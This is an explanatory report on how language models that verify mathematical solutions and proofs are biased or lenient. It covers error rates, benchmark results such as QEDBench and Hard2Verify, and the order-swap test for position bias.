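# Biases in language models that check mathematical reasoning

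## What a mathematical verifier does and what counts as bias

A mathematical verifier is a model that judges whether a solution to a mathematical problem, or a single step of it, is correct. Developers use verifiers to mark answers, grade proofs, pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and supply the reward when they train another model. The verifier is usually a language model that reads the solution as text. A solution has features that don't affect whether it is correct, such as its length, layout, tone and author, and whether it comes first or second when the verifier reads two solutions. A verifier is biased if its verdicts change with these features, and the bias affects every mark, selection and reward that depends on those verdicts.

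### A solution with one error

The equation √(x+3) = x − 3 makes a convenient test case. Squaring both sides gives x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9, which rearranges to x² − 7x + 6 = 0 and factors as (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0, so x is 1 or 6. Squaring, however, can let in values that do not satisfy the original equation. With x = 6 both sides equal 3. With x = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is −2, so the only solution is 6. Here is a flawed solution, with its steps numbered from 0:

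- Step 0. Square both sides: x + 3 = (x − 3)².
- Step 1. Expand and collect terms: x² − 7x + 6 = 0.
- Step 2. Factor: (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0, so x = 1 or x = 6.
- Step 3. The equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = 6.

The algebra is correct through Step 2, which shows that any solution must be 1 or 6. Step 3, the claim that both numbers are solutions, is false. The correct version has the same first three steps, then substitutes both values into the original equation and keeps only 6.

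### The forms a verifier takes

Verifiers differ in what they read and what they return.

| Verifier | Input | Output | Right output for the flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of one solution | Problem, solution | "Correct" or "incorrect", or a score | Incorrect |
| Judge comparing two | Problem, two solutions | The better one or a tie; in some designs also "both" or "neither" | The other solution, if that one is correct |
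| Process reward model | Problem, solution split into steps | A score for each step | High for Steps 0 to 2, low for Step 3 |
| Error detector | Problem, numbered steps | Number of the first wrong step, or −1 | 3 |
| Proof grader | Problem, proof, usually a rubric | Points, for example 0 to 7 | Part of the marks |

A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to mark work without training it for the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt, instructing the model to act as a teacher evaluating a student's answer, reason step by step and put "correct" or "incorrect" in a box at the end. The trained counterpart is an outcome reward model, which assigns one score to the whole solution (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*).

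A comparing judge reads two solutions together and, in the simplest version, names the better one or declares a tie. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, instead asked their judges whether both solutions were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. The extra options matter in mathematics because the better of two solutions may still be wrong. Their judges did worst when both solutions were wrong, while the four best judges recognised two correct solutions more than 95% of the time. Choosing among n solutions takes n − 1 comparisons in a knockout tournament and n(n − 1)/2 if every pair is compared.

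A process reward model reads a problem and its solution up to a given step, then scores that step between 0 and 1. Some of these models compute the score directly. Others, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls generative, write a critique of the step first. To rank whole solutions, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. If a model scores the four steps above at 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.30, the product is about 0.27. If the last score were 0.95 instead, the product would be about 0.87 and the flawed solution would rank with good ones.

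An error detector identifies where a solution goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires detectors to find only the earliest wrong step, because later steps can follow validly from a false value and so have no clear status. A process reward model can serve as an error detector once it has a cut-off score. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, reports the first step that scores below 0.5. The correct label can be debatable. ProcessBench counts missing conditions as errors, so a strict annotator might fault Step 0 of the flawed solution for not recording that x must be at least 3. This report places the error at Step 3, which contains the first false statement.

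Many proofs have no final answer to check, and a proof can be partly right, so a proof grader awards points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gave graders a problem and a proof, with or without a reference solution and a marking scheme, and asked for a whole number from 0 to 7. Its marking scheme for one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad awards 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for four checkpoints, caps the total at 5 if the main lemma is flawed, and gives nothing for merely stating theorems. The scores from the automatic proof grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) correlated strongly with those of human experts, at 0.93 to 0.96.

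### Where these verifiers came from

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the trained verifier for word problems. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each school-level training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the verifier picked the best of 100 new solutions, which helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. Cobbe and colleagues noted two weaknesses. Labels based on final answers reward flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. Verifiers much smaller than the solver also still worked, so the researchers suspected that the verifiers relied on coarse heuristics and did little thorough checking.

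Large-scale step-level supervision followed in May 2023, when Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. Because human labels are expensive, later researchers looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one line of research that judges a step by how often sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. LeanPRM itself takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

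Systematic study of language models as judges began in June 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues focused mainly on chat assistants, but they named position bias, verbosity bias and self-enhancement bias, and they tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions with the answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date, but researchers have studied the three biases ever since.

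### Bias, random error and inability

A verifier is biased with respect to a feature of its input when its verdicts change systematically with that feature, even though the feature is irrelevant to correctness. To test for bias, an experimenter changes the feature, leaves the mathematics unchanged and compares the verdicts. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this test. A judge reads an instruction I, a question Q and a response R, and returns a verdict y. The experimenter then replaces R with an altered version g(R), or alters I, and the judge returns a new verdict ŷ. The alteration must preserve correctness and, as far as possible, meaning, but be large enough that it could affect the verdict. Ye and colleagues treat a difference between y and ŷ as a sign of bias.

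A difference between two verdicts is not enough to establish bias, because language models can give different verdicts on identical input. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave each proof to each judge three times with the same prompt. On one test set, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B returned the same verdict all three times for only 76.8% of the proofs. Random error of this sort has no preferred direction, so it averages out over many trials, while a bias remains. Bias should therefore be estimated as a difference between rates. If a judge accepts 30 of 100 wrong solutions in plain wording and 45 of the same 100 in formal wording, the estimated style bias on wrong solutions is 15 percentage points, and repeated runs will show whether chance could explain it.

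Inability to do the mathematics is different from bias. A model that does not recognise that squaring an equation may add false roots will accept the flawed solution regardless of its wording, its position or the name attached to it. Inability can also lead to wrong rejections. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that harder problems mainly reduced verifiers' ability to recognise correct solutions and had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. It suggests that verifiers tend to work out their own solution for comparison, so a mistake in that solution can lead them to reject a correct one.

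A verifier may miss an error that it is able to find, though. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged answers to an elementary problem because those answers misled it, even though it solved the problem correctly when asked separately. Naik and colleagues used an automated search to find 12 prompts that together enabled the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to find nearly all of 140 known errors in proofs, whereas the strictest single prompt found 108. The search tuned the prompts on those same 140 proofs, so the result overstates how well the method works, but it shows that the model could find errors it missed with an ordinary prompt. A simple control for the running example is to have the verifier solve √(x+3) = x − 3 itself several times. If it reliably answers 6 and still accepts the flawed solution, the cause is probably something other than inability.

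Leniency, a general tendency to accept too much, should also be named separately, since several papers call it bias. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a "positive bias" of up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that a judge's average score for university-level proofs exceeded the human experts' average by that much. Ma and colleagues likewise report a grader's average signed error as its bias, alongside the average size of its errors. A grader can have no bias in this sense and still make sizeable errors. With no reference material, OpenAI's o3 model scored an average of 0.92 points out of 7 above the experts. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, that average excess disappeared, but the model's scores still differed from the experts' by 0.96 points on average, some too high and others too low.

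Correlations in an ordinary test set cannot establish a bias. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that marks a proof correct only if the text contains a row of three dashes and the problem does not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right for 65% of the test proofs, more than GPT-4.1 got right. Language models often fail at geometry, and the OpenAI reasoning models, which produced more correct proofs than the others, habitually put dashes between sections. A verifier could score well by picking up such cues. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of their judges' verdicts from shallow features of the wording. This suggests a bias, but strong models may simply write in a recognisable way, in which case even a judge that checked every line perfectly would show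 part of this pattern. Changing the wording while keeping the mathematics fixed separates the two explanations.

### Changing the order, the style or the author

In the swap test, a judge that compares two solutions receives the correct and the flawed solution of the equation twice, first with the flawed one on top and then with it below. It should choose the correct solution both times.

Changing only the style of a solution takes more care. A rewriter can change step 3 to "Consequently, the solution set of the given equation is {1, 6}" and add a heading, typeset formulas and a paragraph that restates the problem. This makes the text much longer but leaves the error the same. But adding "substitution confirms both values" changes more than style because it introduces a second false claim, and writing "the candidates are 1 and 6" does too because it removes the original error.

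The marking standard also determines which differences between proofs are only stylistic. Gonzalez and colleagues had judges grade the same proofs under a course rubric, which calls for step-by-step derivation, and under an expert rubric, which allows proofs to omit steps that are trivial to a specialist. A correct solution that says only "x = 1 fails" might lose a mark under the course rubric and none under the expert one. An experimenter therefore has to fix the standard before calling a changed verdict a bias.

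Researchers can test the effect of authorship in two ways. One is to keep the flawed text word for word and change only the name attached to it, say from a famous model to an obscure one. The other is to collect solutions that different models, including the judge, wrote themselves, all with the false root left in. The second is closer to practice, but wording and length vary along with the author. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had this problem in 2023. They could not easily rephrase one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, and they left open whether their judges favoured themselves.

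### Two error rates and the share of accepted solutions that are correct

A verifier that accepts or rejects solutions can make two kinds of error. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions it rejects. Accepting the answer {1, 6} adds to the false acceptance rate, and rejecting the version that keeps only 6 adds to the false rejection rate. A bias may change either rate or both.

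Someone who uses the verifier as a filter wants to know how many of the accepted solutions are right, and that depends on the solver as well. Let p be the solver's accuracy, TPR the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts (1 minus the false rejection rate), and FPR the false acceptance rate. Of all solutions, a fraction p·TPR is correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)·FPR is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is therefore

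p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Lu and colleagues call this share precision and subtract p from it to get the verifier gain, which is positive exactly when TPR exceeds FPR.

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the solver is right 60% of the time, 82% of the accepted solutions are correct. If every solution is then written in formal wording, and this raises the false acceptance rate to 45%, as in the invented figures above, while the verifier still accepts 90% of correct solutions, the share falls to 75%. For a solver that is right only 20% of the time, the same change lowers the share from 43% to 33%, so two thirds of the accepted solutions are wrong.

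FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers use "false positive" to mean different things. For Lu et al., it is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. For Naik et al., it is a correct proof that the verifier rejects. The second usage makes sense if the verifier's task is to detect errors, so that an error is the positive case. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) follows this convention by coding a step as 1 if it contains an error. Cobbe et al. and Lightman et al. use the term for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning.

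This difference in definitions can reverse the meaning of a finding. Naik and colleagues report that small models have a false negative rate 13.3 percentage points higher on average than frontier models, while their false positive rate is comparable or lower, with a mean difference of only 1.1 points. In their paper, a false negative is a flawed proof that the verifier accepts, so the finding means that small models accept flawed proofs far more often. Under the definitions of Lu and colleagues, the same figures would mean that small models are too strict. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses the terms false acceptance and false rejection for the results below, whatever the original paper called them.

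## Measuring how often a verifier accepts wrong work and rejects right work

To measure the two error rates, a tester runs the verifier on solutions with reliable labels and counts its mistakes on correct and wrong solutions separately. Many papers instead report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels. Accuracy combines the two error rates according to the test set's mix of correct and wrong solutions, so a verifier that accepts nearly everything can still score well if most of the solutions are correct.

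### How one accuracy figure conceals leniency

Suppose three judges mark the same 200 solutions, of which 160 are correct and 40 are wrong. The figures are invented.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted (of 160) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 40) | Accuracy | Share of accepted solutions that are correct | Accuracy with 40 correct and 160 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 40 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
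| B | 150 | 30 | 80% | 83% | 39% |
| C | 128 | 8 | 80% | 94% | 80% |

All three judges have an accuracy of 80%. Judge A accepts everything, so its verdicts carry no information, and judge B accepts three quarters of the wrong solutions. The last column shows each judge's accuracy when its error rates stay the same but the proportions of right and wrong solutions are swapped. Accuracy falls sharply for A and B and stays the same for C.

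A test set with few correct solutions also makes a harsh verifier look better than it is. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested inexpensive judges on 435 proofs that experts had graded for Ma and colleagues. The experts passed 94 of the proofs, or 21.6%, so a program that failed every proof would agree with the experts 78.4% of the time.

Researchers use several summary scores to correct for this. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two shares, so it drops towards zero when either one does. Judge A scores 50% on balanced accuracy and 0 on balanced F1; judge B scores 59% and 39%. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference.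 Judge A gets 0, B gets 0.23 and C gets 0.49. Kappa is only roughly comparable across test sets, although *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* treats it as comparable. With the reversed mix, judge B's kappa falls to 0.09 even though its error rates have not changed. It is safest to report the two error rates.

### Where the labels come from

A verifier's measured error rates are reliable only if the solutions it checks are labeled accurately. The simplest way to label a solution is to compare its final answer with a known one. Suppose a solver reduces √(x+3) = x − 3 to the candidates 1 and 6, then discards 1 "because it is odd". The final answer, 6, is right, but the reasoning is invalid. Answer matching labels this solution correct, so a verifier that rejects it is scored as making a false rejection, while a lenient verifier that accepts it is scored as correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026),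 in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, object to answer matching for this reason, and add that in mathematics a claim counts as established only once it has a sound proof.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, used SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, to label answers right or wrong. Of the errors its three best judges made, 60% to 65% were acceptances of wrong answers. Some of the rest were rejections of competition solutions with unusual notation or derivations. Because the labels are based only on final answers, they don't show whether any of those derivations were faulty. The 60% to 65% also depends on the mix of right and wrong solutions. In the table above, acceptances make up 20% of judge C's errors with the first mix and 80% with the reversed one.

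Human annotators can judge the reasoning directly by labelling each step. For *HARD2VERIFY*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from ten Olympiad-level competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt them. Removing badly formatted responses left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Mathematically trained annotators labelled 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as incorrect, in a process that took over 500 hours and included three rounds of review. A step counted as correct only if it was true, was adequately supported and did not rest on an earlier mistake.

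Other benchmarks do not follow that last rule. If the flawed solution of √(x+3) = x − 3 continued with "Step 4. The solutions add up to 7", Pandit and colleagues' rule would make Step 4 wrong because it uses the false root. ProcessBench would not label Step 4, since it records only the earliest error. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* that the earliest error is often the wrong one to record, because proofs written by models tend to contain small slips, such as a misused symbol, before the mistake that invalidates the proof. Their annotators therefore read the whole proof and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. If a proof's only error is a notation slip, a verifier that accepts it is right by this standard but too lenient by Pandit and colleagues' standard.

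Experts can grade whole proofs, but they disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can be expected to match them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators graded the same solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

Inserting errors on purpose gives the tester more control, because the tester knows what is wrong and where, and can vary the severity. Ospanov and colleagues made 48 solutions by damaging reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad so that each would lose particular points under the marking scheme. Logical gaps were the most common inserted fault, at 27 of the 77 entries in their tally, followed by 18 misapplied theorems and 12 conceptual errors. But Pandit and colleagues point out that inserted errors may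 not resemble the ones models make, and that the surrounding text may differ in style from a model's own writing. Results also depend on who inserts the errors. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 damage solutions to the same problems automatically, and judges agreed with the intended grades somewhat better on these than on the set made by people.

Lean can check a formal proof with near certainty, but Gonzalez and colleagues had two reasons for preferring expert labels in QEDBench. A model that translates a problem into formal language may prove a weaker or different statement, so an expert still has to check the translation. Models at the time also struggled to write Lean proofs at this level, so the benchmark would partly have measured skill in Lean programming. Formal checking has since become more practical. *LeanPRM* includes a benchmark that labels a written proof correct if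 the matching Lean code compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the prose follows the formal steps. The compiler is reliable, but the reviewing model is a verifier too and could err. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid translation by stating their problems in a very small formal language. This lets them label proofs mechanically, but the proofs look nothing like ordinary mathematical writing.

### QEDBench: seven judges against 48 experts

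Gonzalez and colleagues built QEDBench from 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate proof problems in ten areas. They took the problems from textbooks and qualifying examinations and reworded each one by hand. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs in total: Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, GPT-5 Pro, o3-deep-research and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Memorised solutions seem to have had little effect on the scores, because proofs for problems with a solution on the web scored only 0.017 higher on average than proofs for problems without one.

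The 48 experts had doctoral-level training and spent a total of over 1,000 hours grading within their own fields. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They had instructions to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever method it used. They graded each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and a proof passed at 0.9 or above. A proof could pass with an oversight, such as leaving out a small edge case, but an actual error in a claim or calculation lowered the grade to 0.75.

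Seven judges then graded every proof: GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick. Each had to give a score before justifying it.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed, which is its false acceptance rate. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated best with the experts', but its false acceptance rate was still 38.0%. One graph theory proof never assumed that the graph was connected, which the result requires. The expert gave it 0.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 and praised its structure.

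DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues call the best alignment on strictness. Much of this closeness comes from errors that cancel out. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs, which raised its pass rate by 12.8 points, and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones, which lowered it by 8.3 points. A pass rate that matches the experts' is therefore not evidence that a judge passed the right proofs.

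Some false acceptances are near misses, such as a proof that an expert graded 0.75 and a judge graded 0.9, which are adjacent grades on the scale. Gonzalez and colleagues report many proofs at 0.75, and GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by only 0.13 on average. Maverick's leniency, however, persisted when the researchers replaced the six-value scale with pass or fail. When judges also wrote a critique, they often described a serious flaw but still gave a generous score. Dense typesetting explains a little of the leniency of Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, and favouritism towards a judge's own model family explains almost none of it.

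#### Differences between areas of mathematics

Judges were lenient in some areas of mathematics and harsh in others. In combinatorics, Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts', compared with about 0.11 above across all areas, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that combinatorial proofs can look rigorous while containing errors, and that judges penalise proofs for leaving out routine steps in contour integrals, which experts accept.

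Part of this pattern would appear even if a judge behaved identically in every area. A judge that always accepts half of the wrong proofs and rejects 5% of the correct ones would give a pass rate about 34 points too high in an area where 30% of the proofs are correct, and about 2 points too low where 95% are correct. The solvers did badly in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 27.3% of problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 9.1%, and they were close to perfect in complex analysis. So the surplus in combinatorics may mostly reflect the high share of wrong proofs there. The deficit in complex analysis is harder to explain this way, because a judge can fall 0.14 below the experts only by taking marks off work that they credited. False acceptance and false rejection rates for each area would show more clearly than average scores whether judges behave differently across areas.

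#### Stricter instructions

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether judges would agree more closely with the experts under their course rubric, which is stricter than the expert rubric and penalises proofs that use advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. The error rates under the course rubric were as follows.

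| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.7% | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 72.1% | 3.4% |

Maverick's accuracy is only 3 points below DeepSeek-V3's, but it accepts about twice as many flawed proofs. A verifier that accepted every proof would have had an accuracy of 67.7%.

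The stricter rubric lowered the false acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points for Maverick, 3.6 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's false rejection rate rose from 12.3% to 16.1%. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that judges are largely insensitive to rubrics, but their design cannot fully support this because the experts graded only under the expert rubric. A judge that followed the course rubric perfectly would depart from the experts' grades whenever a proof used an advanced theorem without deriving it, which would lower its correlation with them. The results do show that a stricter rubric did not correct the judges' leniency towards proofs that the experts had failed.

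### Results from newer and stronger models

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested 11 models, including several more recent ones, on 888 expert-labeled proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-examination level. The rates below cover only the models' verdicts.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-high | 26.2% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
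| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.9% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

The models that accepted fewer flawed proofs generally rejected more sound ones, except for GPT-5.2, which did poorly on both measures. Newer models were not necessarily stricter. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the second-best proofs but had the highest false acceptance rate. These rates come from difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues first had Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each proof several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. The models would probably make fewer errors on ordinary proofs, and this selection may have especially raised Intern-S2's own error rates.

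GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 112 flawed proofs and rejected 95 correct ones. In 94 of the 95 rejections, the model was too strict, treating a customary omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Of the flawed proofs it accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and 25 had structural faults, such as an unfinished argument. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted more flawed proofs (251) but rejected fewer correct ones (17).

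Models that were better at proving tended to be stricter verifiers, but only slightly better ones overall. Kong and colleagues had 11 models attempt 31 doctoral-level problems and grade proofs for the same problems. A model's success at proving had a rank correlation of 0.78 with its ability to reject flawed proofs, −0.49 with its ability to accept sound ones, and 0.21 with its balanced F1. The small sample makes these estimates rough, but they are evidence against choosing a verifier by its score at solving problems.

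A verifier can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues required the explanation and the location of the error to match the experts' analysis, the average share of flawed proofs that models properly rejected fell by 12.3 points. *FaithSieve* (2026) found a similar gap for GPT-5.4 on algebra and number theory proofs. The model gave the right verdict on 88.3% of proofs but correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in only 72.3%. Rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason does no harm if the verifier is only used to filter solutions, but it is a failure in error detection.

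Earlier step-level tests showed the same leniency in weaker models. Hard2Verify (Pandit and colleagues) evaluated 29 verifiers, and GPT-5 came first with a balanced F1 of 85.8% on single steps and 69.7% at finding the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3% at finding the first error in ProcessBench but scored only 37.3% on Hard2Verify. The weaker verifiers failed because they marked nearly every step correct. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a balanced F1 of 24.7%, which together imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. The wrong steps that verifiers accepted typically lacked support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted an identity in general after proving it at a single point, and the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. Errors by the weakest solver, Claude Sonnet 4, were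 the easiest to catch, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed errors most often in its own solutions.

In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues reported how 20 models graded their deliberately damaged Olympiad solutions. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered grades:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i points and the other j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen if their grades were unrelated. Because the weights are squared, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Agreement between the two human annotators was 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, a minimum the researchers borrowed from automated scoring in education, and their own grading method, MABGrader, reached at most 0.66. Without those materials, the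 best model reached 0.53.

Most of the models graded too generously even when given the marking scheme. In single runs, GPT-4o's grades (out of 7) averaged 3.1 points above the human grade, Gemini 3 Pro's 1.4 and GPT-5's 1.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 2.1 points too generous with its reasoning mode off and 0.6 points too severe with it on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's errors averaged almost exactly zero, but its grades were still off by about 1.5 points in one direction or the other. The set is a limited measure of harshness because only six entries in the error tally are for solutions without an inserted error, which leaves very little correct work for a judge to reject.

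Not all recent judges are lenient. In the replication on Ma and colleagues' proofs, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 3 to 7 percentage points fewer proofs than the experts did, depending on which model had written them. The inexpensive judges in that study reached kappas of 0.61 to 0.73 on proofs that were mostly wrong. The newest models with published results in this area are GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), all of which *LeanPRM* tested on its Lean-based labels in October 2026. Their average accuracy on step labels ranged from 71.7% to 80.3%, but a single accuracy figure per model doesn't show whether its errors were mostly accepting wrong steps or rejecting correct ones.

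### Why the baseline comes before any test for a specific bias

A verifier's ordinary error rates limit what a test for a specific bias can detect. Judge A accepts every solution regardless of wording, layout or author, so a style test would find no bias in it. Judge B already accepts 75% of wrong solutions, so formal wording can raise its false acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while judge C's could rise by 80. A small measured bias may mean that the verifier is insensitive to style, or that it has little room to become more lenient.

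The baseline also guards against mistaking a difference in quality for a bias. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones, regardless of who wrote them. If one solver is right 90% of the time, the judge will pass 85% of its work, 5 points less than it should. If another is right half the time, the judge will pass 65%, 15 points more than it should. The judge seems to favour the second solver by 20 points, even though authorship had no effect. Comparing the two solvers' correct solutions with each other, and their wrong solutions with each other, removes this apparent bias.

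Measuring how a change in wording affects a judge requires both error rates before and after the change. Suppose formal wording raises the false acceptance rate from 30% to 45%. If the false rejection rate falls from 20% to 5%, the judge has become more willing to accept solutions, whether right or wrong. If the false rejection rate stays at 20%, the judge has become worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. An experiment that uses only wrong solutions cannot distinguish these cases because it does not measure false rejections.

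A stable estimate of the false acceptance rate requires enough wrong solutions in the test set. With n independent wrong solutions and a false acceptance rate r, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). At r = 50%, this is about 8 percentage points with 40 wrong solutions and 2.5 points with 400. If a solver is right 80% of the time, a set of 200 of its solutions contains only 40 wrong ones. That is too few to measure a modest bias unless the experimenter compares verdicts on the same solutions before and after the change being tested.

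A baseline measured in one set-up does not carry over to another. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to label every step instead of giving the number of the first wrong step, Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 at finding the first error rose from 52.5% to 62.8%, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2% to 33.6%. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its step-level score from 61.5% to 74.6%. A tester should therefore measure the baseline with the same prompt, reasoning setting and kind of solutions as the bias test that follows.

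## Testing whether order changes the verdict

Order is the easiest irrelevant feature to vary. The swap test changes no words in either solution, so the tester cannot accidentally alter the mathematics.

### Running the swap test

1. Collect pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and call them A and B.
2. Show the judge A first and B second. Record which solution it chooses, not which place.
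3. Start a new conversation, show B first and A second, and change nothing else.
4. Sort the pairs by what the judge did: chose the correct solution both times, chose the wrong one both times, chose whatever came first, or chose whatever came second.

A pair flips if the judge chooses the same position in both orders, because it has then chosen two different solutions. The tester should report the share of pairs that flip and the direction of the flips. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measures direction as the share of flipped pairs on which the judge chose the first position, so 50% means the flips are split evenly between the two positions.

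Here is an invented result for 200 pairs.

| What the judge chose | Pairs | Right when the correct solution comes first | Right when it comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct solution both times | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| The wrong solution both times | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first place | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always the second place | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 170 (85%) | 150 (75%) |

The flip rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%, and three quarters of the flips favour whichever solution comes first. A tester who always puts the correct solution first will measure 85% accuracy, and one who always puts it second will measure 75%. Shuffling the order gives a fair average of about 80%, but it doesn't show that one verdict in five depends on the order.

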